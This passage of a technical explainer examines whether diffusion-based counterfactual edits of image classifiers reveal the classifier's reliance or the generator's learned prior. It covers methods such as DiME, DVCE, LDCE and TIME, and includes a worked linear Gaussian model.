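# Whether diffusion counterfactual edits reflect the classifier or the diffusion model's learned prior

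## What is a diffusion counterfactual edit, and why might it not describe the classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "young" or "old" for a photograph of a face. It contains millions of adjustable numbers, and reading them does not reveal which parts of a picture determine the class. One way to find out is to use a diffusion counterfactual, an edited version of the picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. A diffusion model, a second neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step, makes the edit. People then compare the two pictures, hoping to see what the classifier responds to. If the face has gained wrinkles and the label has changed from "young" to "old", the classifier presumably relies on wrinkles.

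That inference may be wrong because two networks produced the edit. The diffusion model, or generator, learned from its training images what faces look like, including which attributes tend to occur together. This learned distribution of images is its prior. The prior can introduce changes that the classifier being explained does not use.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

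Counterfactual explanations came into machine learning from philosophy. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate them with an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the score would have been different if some variables had had other values and "all other variables had remained constant". An ideal counterfactual also changes the values as little as possible.

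For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal M$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x$ is the edited one, and $d$ is a distance between them. The classifier's output $f$ is positive for the original class and negative for the other, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic images. The solution is the nearest realistic image on the other side of the classifier's decision boundary.

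If $\tilde x$ doesn't have to be realistic, the search tends to end in an adversarial example, an image that the classifier puts in the wrong class because of changes people can hardly see. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that searching for a counterfactual is the same as searching for an adversarial example under the right choice of distance. They suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as being close to the original. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) instead distinguishes the two by whether the new label must be wrong, which is required only of an adversarial example, and by closeness to the original, which matters more for a counterfactual. Faint pixel noise can flip the label, but it conveys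 nothing to a viewer about wrinkles or hair. The generator keeps the search among realistic images, where people can see and name the changes.

### Noising, denoising and guidance

A diffusion model involves two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until nothing of the picture is left. The reverse process starts from noise and removes it, again in many steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and showed that the method could produce high-quality images. The noisy version of a picture at any step $t$ has a simple formula:

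$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here, $x$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size, and $\alpha_t$ is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The step number $t$ therefore sets the noise level, from a mostly clean picture at small $t$ to almost pure noise at the largest $t$.

Only the reverse process needs training. Each training step adds noise to an image at a randomly chosen level and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its noise prediction. The trained network can then remove noise gradually. Given $z_t$, it yields a mean $\mu(z_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(z_t)$, and the next, slightly cleaner image $z_{t-1}$ is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Where noise has wiped out a detail, the network fills it in with something that was common in similar surroundings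 in its training images, which is how the learned prior affects the image.

Left to itself, the generator produces some plausible image or other. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered it towards a chosen class with a technique they call classifier guidance. It shifts the mean at every denoising step:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)+s\,\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y\mid z_t),\;\Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

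A classifier assigns probability $p(y\mid z_t)$ to the target class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y\mid z_t)$ is the direction of change in the pixel values that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The user picks the scale $s$, which multiplies the gradient to set the strength of the classifier's influence. The generator's variance $\Sigma$ also multiplies the gradient, so the classifier has more influence while the next step is still uncertain and little once the image is nearly final.

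Behind the formula stands a sum. If $p(z_t)$ is the generator's distribution over noisy images, then

$$\nabla\log\big(p(z_t)\,p(y\mid z_t)\big)=\nabla\log p(z_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid z_t)$$

The first term on the right comes from the generator and moves the image towards ones that resemble its training data. The second comes from the classifier and moves the image towards the target class. Each step adds the two terms and starts from the previous step's result, so the generator's later changes depend on what the classifier has already changed. A viewer cannot tell from the finished image which term produced which change.

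Dhariwal and Nichol found that with a scale of $s=1$ and a generator trained without class labels, their classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, but the images did not look like that class. Larger scales brought the probability close to 100% and made the images match. A classifier's output can therefore change a lot before a person would agree that the image shows the class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) says that guided sampling can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. The generator makes invisible changes less likely, but the edit is still driven by the classifier's gradient, which can also produce adversarial examples.

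### The DiME procedure

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guiding classifier on noisy images so that it could work on $z_t$ directly, but a classifier that needs explaining has usually been trained only on clean photographs. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced a method called DiME to get around this problem. According to *FiRe* (2026), a recent paper on the same task, DiME was the first method to use guided denoising for visual counterfactual explanation, and diffusion methods have since become a major direction in the field because of their strong image priors. DiME is the standard case, and most later methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

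Jeanneret and colleagues tested it on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling or young. They trained their generator on these photographs without the labels.

DiME first adds noise to the input photograph, stopping at step 60 of the generator's 200. This keeps the photograph's coarse structure but removes much of the fine detail. The method then works back towards step 0. At each step it needs a clean image to run the classifier on, so the generator fully denoises the current image, without guidance, to estimate the finished result. DiME runs the classifier under study on this estimate (or, at the first step, on the original photograph) and takes the gradient for the target class.

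A second term keeps the edit close to the original. It measures perceptual distance, which means that it compares how a standard image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. Together the two terms form a loss, a quantity that the procedure tries to make small:

$$L=\lambda_c\,L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_p\,L_{\text{perc}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ falls as the classifier's score for the target class rises, and $L_{\text{perc}}$ grows as the estimate moves away from the original photograph. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_p$ balance the two. The generator takes one denoising step, guided by the direction that lowers $L$ instead of the plain classifier gradient. To carry the gradient from the clean estimate back to the noisy image, DiME divides it by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. This shortcut avoids backpropagating through the whole chain of denoising steps, which would have to be held in memory.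 The process repeats with a new clean estimate until no noise is left.

If the classifier still assigns the finished picture to the original class, DiME starts again with a larger classifier weight, going from $\lambda_c=8$ to 10 and then 15. If none of these works, the attempt counts as a failure. The perceptual weight stays at 30, and a small penalty discourages pixel-by-pixel differences from the original picture. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the generator because each of the 60 steps needs its own clean estimate.

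The procedure nearly always produces the target label. The flip rate, the share of edits that the classifier under study assigns to the target class, was 97.6% for smiling and 98.9% for young. Much of this success comes from the clean estimate. On a small validation sample, the flip rate was 97.9% with it and 19.7% when Jeanneret and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient directly on the noisy image. Larger classifier weights also raised the flip rate. Used alone, a weight of 8 gave 80.1%, a weight of 10 gave 88.0%, and a weight of 15 gave 97.7%. Adding more noise raised the flip rate too, from 92.4% when starting at step 50 to 99.7% when starting at step 70, but the average difference from the original pixels also grew. More noise leaves more of the photograph for the generator to fill in.

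In this loop, the generator both performs the denoising steps and produces the clean estimates on which DiME computes the classifier's gradient. The gradient therefore depends partly on how the generator has completed the image.

### Where a change in the edit can come from

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "young", and a method such as DiME edits the photograph until the classifier labels it "old". The new face has wrinkles, and its brown hair has turned grey. The edit targeted age, and the hair colour changed with it. Does the classifier use hair colour to judge age?

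The classifier may rely on hair colour, meaning that its output changes when the hair changes colour and everything else in the picture stays fixed. If it does, the classifier's gradient pushed the hair towards grey, and the edit reflects the classifier.

The grey hair may just as easily have come from the generator. Perhaps the classifier responds only to skin, and its gradient pushed only towards wrinkles. Wrinkled faces often have grey hair in the generator's training photographs, so once wrinkles began to appear, the generator became more likely to fill in the hair blurred by noise as grey. In that case, the grey hair reflects a correlation in the training photographs.

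The change may instead come from another part of the editing method. Some methods use a helper classifier to make the guidance smoother or more meaningful, and the helper may be the one that responds to hair. The optimisation can also introduce artefacts. Jeanneret and colleagues observed that a very strong gradient adds noise the generator cannot process, and that the generator turns this noise into artefacts that may happen to coincide with patterns that affect the classifier.

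The edited photograph could look the same in all of these cases. The flipped label doesn't distinguish between them either, because the classifier labels the picture as a whole. The picture crossed the decision boundary with both wrinkles and grey hair added, so we can't tell from the flip how much each contributed.

Counterfactuals for tabular data are easier to interpret. Wachter and colleagues computed them for a small network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, a test score and race. They argued that, with the distance measures they used, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the prediction for that person depends on race. The argument works because every altered variable adds to the distance, so altering one that does not help to move the score makes the counterfactual worse. A change in a diffusion counterfactual does not guarantee that the classifier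 depends on what changed. The closeness term discourages unnecessary changes, but the generator's pull towards typical images works against it, and nothing holds "all other variables" constant.

Researchers read such edits as evidence of what the classifier relies on. When Jeanneret and colleagues edited photographs of men until a classifier labelled them female, the faces acquired heavy makeup and lipstick, and the researchers suspected that the classifier mainly relies on these attributes. They may well be right. They report that in two edits from female to male, removing the makeup was enough to flip the prediction. But the generator had redrawn these faces too, so it may have changed more than the makeup. They also show that many attributes in CelebA occur together to some degree, so a generator trained on it could add lipstick to any face that was becoming more feminine in other ways.

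Researchers have worried that the generator contributes something of its own for about as long as these methods have existed. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues wrote in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) that information about the target class should ideally come only from the classifier being explained. They were criticising an earlier method whose generator was trained with class labels, which might introduce a bias. Their own generator was trained without labels, so that the classifier would have to introduce every class-specific feature. A generator can still contribute features of its own without labels, because one that has never received the label "old" has still learned from photographs in which wrinkles and grey hair appear together.

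Their method also depends on a helper classifier, because the gradients of ordinary classifiers led to tiny, adversarial-looking changes. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) objects that the edits then depend on the helper too and may no longer reflect how the classifier under study decides. It raises a similar objection to a method that puts the target class's name in a text-to-image generator's prompt, since the generator already associates that name with a certain look.

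Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) state the problem most broadly in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They study medical images, where a doctor might want to know what would have made a classifier report a tumour in a scan it labelled healthy. They write that methods that answer with a generated image "explain one black-box model using another", which makes it hard to tell whether the image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or artefacts of the optimisation. They avoid this problem by building counterfactuals without a generator.

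A realistic edit does not necessarily describe the classifier. Kelly and colleagues argue that the most informative image for checking a classifier is one close to the original that the classifier accepts as the other class, and that this need not be the most realistic image. Bender and colleagues likewise distinguish image editing, which aims for quality, from explanation, where an ugly picture that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is worth more than an attractive one that does not. They add that a realistic edit can still exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about its general behavior. Other researchers count the generator's knowledge of which features occur together as a strength. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that builds the classifier into the generator, and lists among its merits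 that the edits respect these correlations.

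## How can an edit change an attribute that the classifier does not use?

Even when a classifier ignores hair, an age edit can still change it. The size of the change depends on how strongly age and hair correlate in the generator's prior and on how much of the photograph remains after noise is added. Both effects are easy to calculate in a small model that represents each image with two numbers. This model does not describe any real generator, but its central matrix also appears in the mathematics of real methods.

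### Two attributes and a linear classifier

Suppose that two numbers describe a face completely: $x_1$ for how old it looks and $x_2$ for how grey the hair is. Across the training photographs each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The generator has learned this distribution perfectly, and it is Gaussian:

$$p(x)\propto\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,x^\top S^{-1}x\big),\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\ r&1\end{pmatrix}$$

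The classifier's score for "old" is $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. With weights $w=(1,0)$ it relies on age alone.

Guidance of strength $s$ multiplies the prior by $\exp(s\,w\cdot x)$, which makes high-scoring faces more probable. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac12x^\top S^{-1}x+s\,w\cdot x=-\tfrac12(x-sSw)^\top S^{-1}(x-sSw)+\text{constant}$$

The guided distribution is therefore a Gaussian with the same covariance $S$, but its mean moves from 0 to $sSw$. For the age-only classifier, $Sw=(1,r)$. If $r=0.6$, each unit of added age brings 0.6 units of added grey hair, even though the classifier's weight on hair is zero. Guidance shifts samples toward older faces, which have greyer hair on average in the prior.

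A classifier that relied only on hair would produce an edit proportional to $(0.6,1)$, which also changes both attributes but in different proportions. If the generator had learned $r=0$, the age-only classifier would produce an edit proportional to $(1,0)$.

The point $sSw$ also maximises the reward $s\,w\cdot x$ minus the penalty $\tfrac12x^\top S^{-1}x$, which grows as a face becomes less typical. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes guided diffusion in general as solving an optimisation problem of this kind, in which the training data determine the penalty.

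### The input photograph and the noise level

So far the model has generated a face from scratch, but a counterfactual starts from a photograph. Let $z$ be the noised photograph and $a$ the share of signal that remains in it (the $\alpha_t$ of the noising formula). The signal-to-noise ratio is $k=a/(1-a)$.

Many clean faces could have led to the same noisy $z$. Their distribution, the posterior, combines the prior with the evidence left in $z$. By Bayes' rule the evidence adds $kI$ to the matrix $S^{-1}$ in the exponent, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the posterior covariance is

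$$C=(S^{-1}+kI)^{-1}$$

$C$ now takes the place of $S$, and guidance moves the mean by $sCw$. For the age-only classifier, the change in hair for each unit of change in age is

$$\frac{C_{21}}{C_{11}}=\frac{r}{1+k(1-r^2)}$$

With $r=0.6$ this gives the following values.

| Signal share $a$ | Ratio $k$ | Hair change per unit of age | Age change per unit of guidance $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
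| 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At full noise, $k=0$ and the hair change returns to 0.6. The correlation with age affects the hair change less as more of the hair stays visible in $z$. A correlation of exactly 1 is an exception, because the formula then gives a hair change of 1 at every noise level, and the remaining signal cannot separate the two attributes.

A penalty on the distance from the original photograph works like extra signal. A quadratic penalty with weight $\rho$ replaces $k$ with $k+\rho$ in the formula. This shrinks the hair change, but a finite penalty never removes it completely.

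Real attributes also differ in how well they survive noise. If age and hair have different signal-to-noise ratios, the formula uses only the ratio for hair. An attribute that shows up equally in $n$ pixels has a ratio of $nk$, because averaging over the pixels reduces the noise. The colour of a large area of hair should therefore be harder to change by accident than a small attribute such as lipstick. For the same reason, the values in the table cannot be matched to particular steps of a method such as DiME.

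The generator alters the photograph even without guidance. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the formula for the best denoiser of Gaussian data. Here, that formula gives an average reconstruction of $kCx$. At $k=1$, an old face with grey hair, $x=(1,1)$, keeps 62% of its distance from the average face. An old face with dark hair, $x=(1,-1)$, keeps only 29%, so its hair becomes greyer and the face younger even without a classifier. A viewer who compares the finished edit with the original sees both this change and the one caused by guidance.

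### The cost of using little noise

Adding as little noise as possible gives the best results in the hair column, but it also weakens the effect of guidance on age. At $k=9$, the same guidance moves age only about a ninth as far as at $k=0.1$, so the edit needs much stronger guidance to reach the decision boundary. Strong guidance also amplifies whatever else the classifier responds to, including patterns people cannot see.

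The model can include such a pattern as a third number for a faint arrangement of pixels that hardly varies among real photographs. Its variance is 0.001, it is uncorrelated with age and hair, and the classifier gives it the same weight as age. For each unit of change in age, the pattern moves about 0.001 units at $k=0.1$, 0.01 units at $k=9$, and half a unit at $k=1000$, which is about 16 times its standard deviation. As the noise vanishes, $C$ approaches $I/k$ and the edit follows $w$, the classifier's gradient, which is also how one makes an adversarial example. More noise suppresses the faint pattern, but through the same covariance that turns the hair grey.

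Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, give a geometric account of the suppression. They assume that real images lie close to a thin curved surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. Training on real images tells a classifier little about directions that leave this surface, and its gradient there is mostly noise. Their remedy uses a normalising flow, an invertible network $g$ that turns simple Gaussian codes into images. They follow the classifier's gradient in the space of codes, and to first order a step of size $\lambda$ changes the image by

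$$\Delta x\approx\lambda\,GG^\top\nabla f$$

where $G$ is the derivative of the image with respect to its code and $\nabla f$ is the classifier's gradient. They prove that, for a well-trained flow, multiplying by $GG^\top$ shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient towards zero as the data become more tightly concentrated around the surface. They also tried it on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where distances are easy to check. In 1,000 successful runs, following the gradient in the original coordinates ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, against 0.01 in the space of codes.

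The result also applies to the two-attribute example, although a flow is not a diffusion model. A linear flow that reproduces the correlated faces must satisfy $GG^\top=S$, so one step changes the face by $\lambda Sw$, which is again proportional to $(1,0.6)$. Multiplying by $GG^\top$ removes adversarial noise, but it also adds grey hair. Better training would not prevent this, because a perfectly trained flow reproduces the correlation. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) raises a different objection, that steps in the space of codes can still leave the data manifold and force the generator to extrapolate.

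Dombrowski and colleagues argue for counterfactuals using a data set in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier trained on it might use size instead of shape, and they expect counterfactuals to expose this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. However, the data contain no large squares, so a generator that is trained on them and keeps strictly to what it learned can enlarge a square only by also turning it into a circle (the case $r=1$). The edit then looks the same whether the classifier uses size or shape.

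### Passing the gradient through the denoiser

In a diffusion method the covariance enters through the denoiser. Given a noisy image $z$, an ideal denoiser's clean estimate is $m(z)=\mathbb E[x\mid z]$, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as the average over all plausible clean signals. Augustin and colleagues run the classifier on such an estimate and take the gradient with respect to the noisy image. By the chain rule, the classifier's gradient $\nabla f$ becomes

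$$\nabla_z f(m(z))=J^\top\nabla f,\qquad J=\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}=\frac{\sqrt a}{1-a}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid z)$$

The last equality holds for an ideal denoiser even if the data are not Gaussian. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a paper on particle-detector data, derives it from the posterior, in which $z$ appears only in the factor $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\sqrt a}{1-a}\,x\cdot z\big)$. A small change to $z$ therefore multiplies the posterior by the exponential of a linear function of $x$. Guidance multiplied the prior by the same kind of factor in the two-attribute model, and here too the mean shifts in the direction of the covariance times the change. At $k=1$, the calculation turns a gradient of $(1,0)$ into a multiple of $(1,0.37)$.

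For whole images, the matrix $J$ describes how each pixel of the clean estimate changes with each pixel of the noisy input. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, interpret it as the correlations the model has learned for that image. *Free Hunch* (2024) works through an extreme case in which all $N$ pixels are perfectly correlated. The guidance at each pixel is then proportional to the sum of the errors at all $N$ pixels, so an error at any one pixel changes every pixel equally.

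This filtering is correct for sampling from the guided distribution. Guo and colleagues show that with Gaussian data and a linear score, the exact guidance term has the form of a gradient taken through the denoiser. They also consider data confined to a flat subspace of pixel space. Guidance with the raw gradient can push generated images out of the subspace, while the gradient through an ideal denoiser always stays inside it, however the data are distributed there. This limits what the edit can explain, because if a classifier relies only on a pattern perpendicular to the subspace, the filtered gradient is zero and the edit does not reveal that reliance.

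DiME divides by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ instead of computing $J$, so in the two-attribute model the classifier's push on the noisy image is exactly $(1,0)$. The edit still changes the hair because the generator has to denoise the image. An ideal generator turns a noisy image $z$ into $m(z)$ on average over its random draws, so a small push $\delta$ on $z$ moves the finished image by $J\delta$ on average. At $k=1$, the remaining denoising steps therefore turn the push $(1,0)$ into a multiple of $(1,0.37)$ again. DiME pushes at every step, and each push is multiplied by the $J$ for its noise level, so early pushes add a good deal of grey hair and late ones add hardly any.

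In Jeanneret and colleagues' example faces, the clean estimates changed most at steps 48 and 36 of the 60 and little towards the end, so most of the visible editing happened while the image was still very noisy. Their test of different starting steps also fits the last column of the table, since more noise let the classifier move the image further. Among successful edits, the average probability of the target class rose from 0.90 when they started at step 50 to 0.95 at step 70, while image quality became slightly worse. The test did not measure other attributes, so it cannot confirm that changes to them also grew.

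Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, compared edits made with and without the clean estimate on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures sorted into object classes. Without the estimate, the flip rate for ConvNeXt, a modern classifier, fell from 95% to 37%, while the rate for a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes stayed at 84%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of $J$, because removing the estimate also means running the classifier on noisy images, which ConvNeXt was not trained on. The resistant classifier's unchanged rate would be expected if the later denoising steps apply the prior anyway, but that classifier's gradients may already point towards realistic changes.

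Filtering by the prior does not reliably prevent adversarial edits either. Augustin and colleagues needed their helper classifier even though they started halfway through the noising process and took the gradient through the denoiser. Väth and colleagues found that, without the helper, 83% of the edits for ConvNeXt still reached the target class, but four other trained classifiers assigned that label in only 1% to 20% of cases.

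### When a used attribute disappears from the edit

The product of a covariance matrix and a classifier's weights was familiar in brain imaging before diffusion models existed. Researchers in that field train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. They also want to know which sensors pick up the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against using the weights to determine this. A classifier may give a large weight to a sensor that records only heartbeat, because subtracting the heartbeat cleans up another sensor's signal. They recommend using the activation pattern instead, which for a single output is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data.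 $\Sigma w$ is the same quantity as $Sw$ in the two-attribute model.

In their worked example, two classes differ in channel 1 but have the same average in channel 2. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$. The activation pattern is proportional to $(1,0)$, so an edit that followed it would change only channel 1, even though the classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight.

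An edit can also leave an attribute unchanged even though the classifier uses it. If the classifier's weights on age and grey hair are $(1,-0.6)$, grey hair counts against "old". The negative weight might correct for hair that makes some faces look older than they are. With $r=0.6$, $Sw=(0.64,0)$, so at full noise the edit doesn't change hair at all. Someone inspecting it would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use hair. With less noise, the edit darkens hair by 0.3 units per unit of age at $k=1$ and by 0.54 units at $k=9$, approaching the 0.6 in the weights.

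Unchanged hair is therefore no better evidence of what the classifier uses than changed hair. Haufe and colleagues are right to look at the pattern, since they want to know where a signal appears in the data. Someone who wants to know what a linear classifier relies on can read this directly from the weights.

### Where the linear Gaussian model fails

With Gaussian data, the posterior covariance at a given noise level is the same for every photograph, but with real data it depends on the photograph. *JaRS* (2026), a study of memorised images in diffusion models, notes that the denoiser's derivative can be viewed as an adaptive linear filter, one that changes with its input. For example, a correlation with grey hair across the whole data set does not affect the edit of a bald man's photograph, because he has no hair to turn grey.

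Many attributes, such as wearing glasses, are also closer to yes-or-no than to a sliding scale. The variance of such an attribute is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability given the noisy image. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A small push can therefore add glasses when it is unclear from the noisy image whether the face has them, but has almost no effect when glasses are still clearly visible. The table's smooth decline with $k$ may in practice be a series of sudden changes, at different noise levels for different photographs.

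A Gaussian model of raw pixels would miss much of the mixing. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) explains that the best linear denoiser mostly combines nearby pixels when image statistics are the same everywhere in the image. It adds that realistic images have more complicated dependencies, which reach further than correlations between pairs of pixels suggest. Wrinkles around the eyes and grey hair at the temples may be linked in this way. The two-attribute model avoids this problem by treating age and hair as single numbers from the start, whereas a real generator has to work them out from the pixels.

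Real classifiers are not linear either, so $w$ changes during the edit. Once the clean estimate has some grey hair, the classifier computes its next gradient on a grey-haired face, where it may respond differently to wrinkles. The clean estimate $m(z)$ is also a blend of many plausible faces, and a nonlinear classifier's output on a blend generally differs from its average output on the faces themselves. DiME avoids the blend by denoising fully to one sample, but its gradient then depends on a random draw.

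Finally, trained denoisers only approximate the ideal one. Graikos and colleagues point out that a trained network's $J$ is not perfectly symmetric, whereas a covariance matrix is, so the link between $J$ and the posterior covariance is inexact. They compared three generators trained on ImageNet, using 100 images at each noise level and the ten directions in which $J$ responds most strongly. The generators that produced better images responded more strongly along these directions, although their denoising errors were almost identical. Two generators with similar denoising errors may therefore filter the same classifier's gradient differently and produce different edits.

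## What else steers the edit in each kind of method?

The two-attribute model contained only a classifier and a generator. Most published methods add another component, such as a second classifier or a set of photographs sorted by predicted class, usually to prevent adversarial edits. This component contains its own information about the target class, which can end up in the edit.

### DVCE: a robust helper classifier

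DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, uses the helper classifier mentioned earlier. The helper is robust, meaning that it resists adversarial changes, and its gradient points more towards visible features. Without it, the edit hardly changed a photograph of a ladybird, yet an ordinary ImageNet classifier labelled the result a weevil with 99% confidence.

At each denoising step DVCE computes both gradients. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study, scaled to length 1, and let $h$ be a vector of length 1 along the part of the helper's gradient that is perpendicular to $v$. If the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the guidance follows

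$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,h\approx 0.87\,v+0.5\,h$$

DVCE uses the direction closest to the helper's gradient within a 30° cone around the classifier's gradient, a step known as cone projection. If the two gradients are less than 30° apart, DVCE uses the helper's gradient unchanged.

A small step along $u$ raises the classifier's target score at 87% of the fastest possible rate. The classifier therefore keeps most of its influence on the label, but may have much less on what a viewer sees, because denoising suppresses the faint, noise-like patterns that make up much of $v$ and preserves the visible features in $h$. The results fit this account when Augustin and colleagues varied the angle of the cone. At 15° or less, where the coefficient of $h$ is at most 0.26, the edits often showed no features of the target class. At 30° or more, all their example images showed such features.

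The mixing happens at nearly every step. In the preprint of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while editing 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases. Each gradient has 196,608 components, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

To defend the method, Augustin and colleagues tried two other robust classifiers as the helper and found that the edits varied only about as much as they do between random seeds. However, all three helpers were trained on ImageNet with the same kind of robustness training, so they may contribute the same features. The published version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, by Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, reports that DVCE's edits look very similar when only the helper guides them.

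Some of DVCE's results suggest that the classifier under study matters. When that classifier was the robust network, edits towards "Granny Smith" added text to the apples. Edits for two ordinary classifiers added no text, although DVCE normally uses the same robust network as their helper. So the edits don't show everything the helper responds to.

Edits towards "bee" are harder to attribute. They added flowers without a bee, and many ImageNet photographs of bees show mostly flowers. The generator's learned correlation between bees and flowers does not easily explain this on its own, since there was no bee for the flowers to accompany. A classifier gradient probably pushed the edits towards flowers, but it could have come from either classifier, since both had learned from those photographs.

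### LDCE: a filter based on the generator

Schrodi and colleagues designed LDCE to avoid the helper, which has to be trained on data similar to the classifier's. LDCE's generator accepts a class label or a text prompt, such as "a photo of a young person", and works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels. Guiding the generator with the classifier's gradient alone gave blurry, unrealistic edits, so LDCE filters the gradient.

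The filter compares the gradient with the generator's own idea of the class. If $\epsilon(z_t,c)$ is the generator's noise prediction for class or prompt $c$ and $\epsilon(z_t)$ is its prediction without one, the difference

$$\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)$$

acts as an implicit classifier, because it shows how the generator would change the image to fit $c$ better. LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's guidance at each position in the compressed image. Where the angle exceeds a threshold, typically 45° or 50°, it sets the classifier's guidance to zero.

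Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that this can suppress the classifier's signal, but they say it does not add features, unlike DVCE's helper. That is true at any single position, but selecting positions across the whole image can create a direction that was not there before. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image generator behind one version of LDCE, stores four numbers at each position, and two unrelated directions in four dimensions are within 50° of each other about 12% of the time. Even if the classifier's gradient were unrelated to the target class, the filter would therefore keep about 12% of the positions, all pointing roughly in the generator's direction. Farid and colleagues' algorithm then rescales what is left to a fixed overall strength, so even a meaningless gradient would, on average, push the image towards the generator's learned version of the class.

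The filter can also hide features that the classifier does rely on. Suppose a classifier recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark. If the prompt "horse" does not lead the generator to draw watermarks, the filter will tend to remove the part of the gradient that would have revealed the shortcut. With a class-conditional generator on ImageNet, filtering made the edits more realistic but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%, so much of what it removed was useful for changing the label. Some of that was presumably adversarial noise, but the filter cannot distinguish noise from a feature that the classifier uses and the generator does not associate with the class. Schrodi and colleagues recommend making edits with several random seeds, since a feature suppressed in one edit may appear in another.

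They also tested some of their conclusions without relying on LDCE. LDCE's age edits often added or removed glasses, so they used a separate editing model to add glasses to 50 photographs of young people and remove them from 50 photographs of old people. Adding glasses moved the classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them moved it by 8.7% towards "young". This suggests that the classifier relies partly on glasses, provided the editing model changed little else. Other LDCE edits suggested that an ImageNet classifier mistakes young bald eagles for kites because they lack white heads. The researchers collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. Using real photographs avoids the generator, but young eagles differ from adults in more than the colour of their heads.

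### TIME: embeddings learned from predictions

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* presents TIME, a later method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, who also developed DiME. They designed it for classifiers whose internals are not accessible, so it needs only the classifier's predictions. Because it doesn't use the classifier's gradient, it also avoids the usual source of adversarial noise.

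TIME learns new embeddings for Stable Diffusion, lists of numbers that each take the place of a word in the prompt. It first learns a context embedding from the classifier's whole training set, to capture what the images have in common. It then groups the images by predicted class and learns an embedding for each group, adjusting the numbers until Stable Diffusion denoises that group's images well. To edit an image, it runs the denoising process backwards with the source-class embedding in the prompt, stops partway, and then denoises with the target-class embedding. If the label has not flipped, it tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

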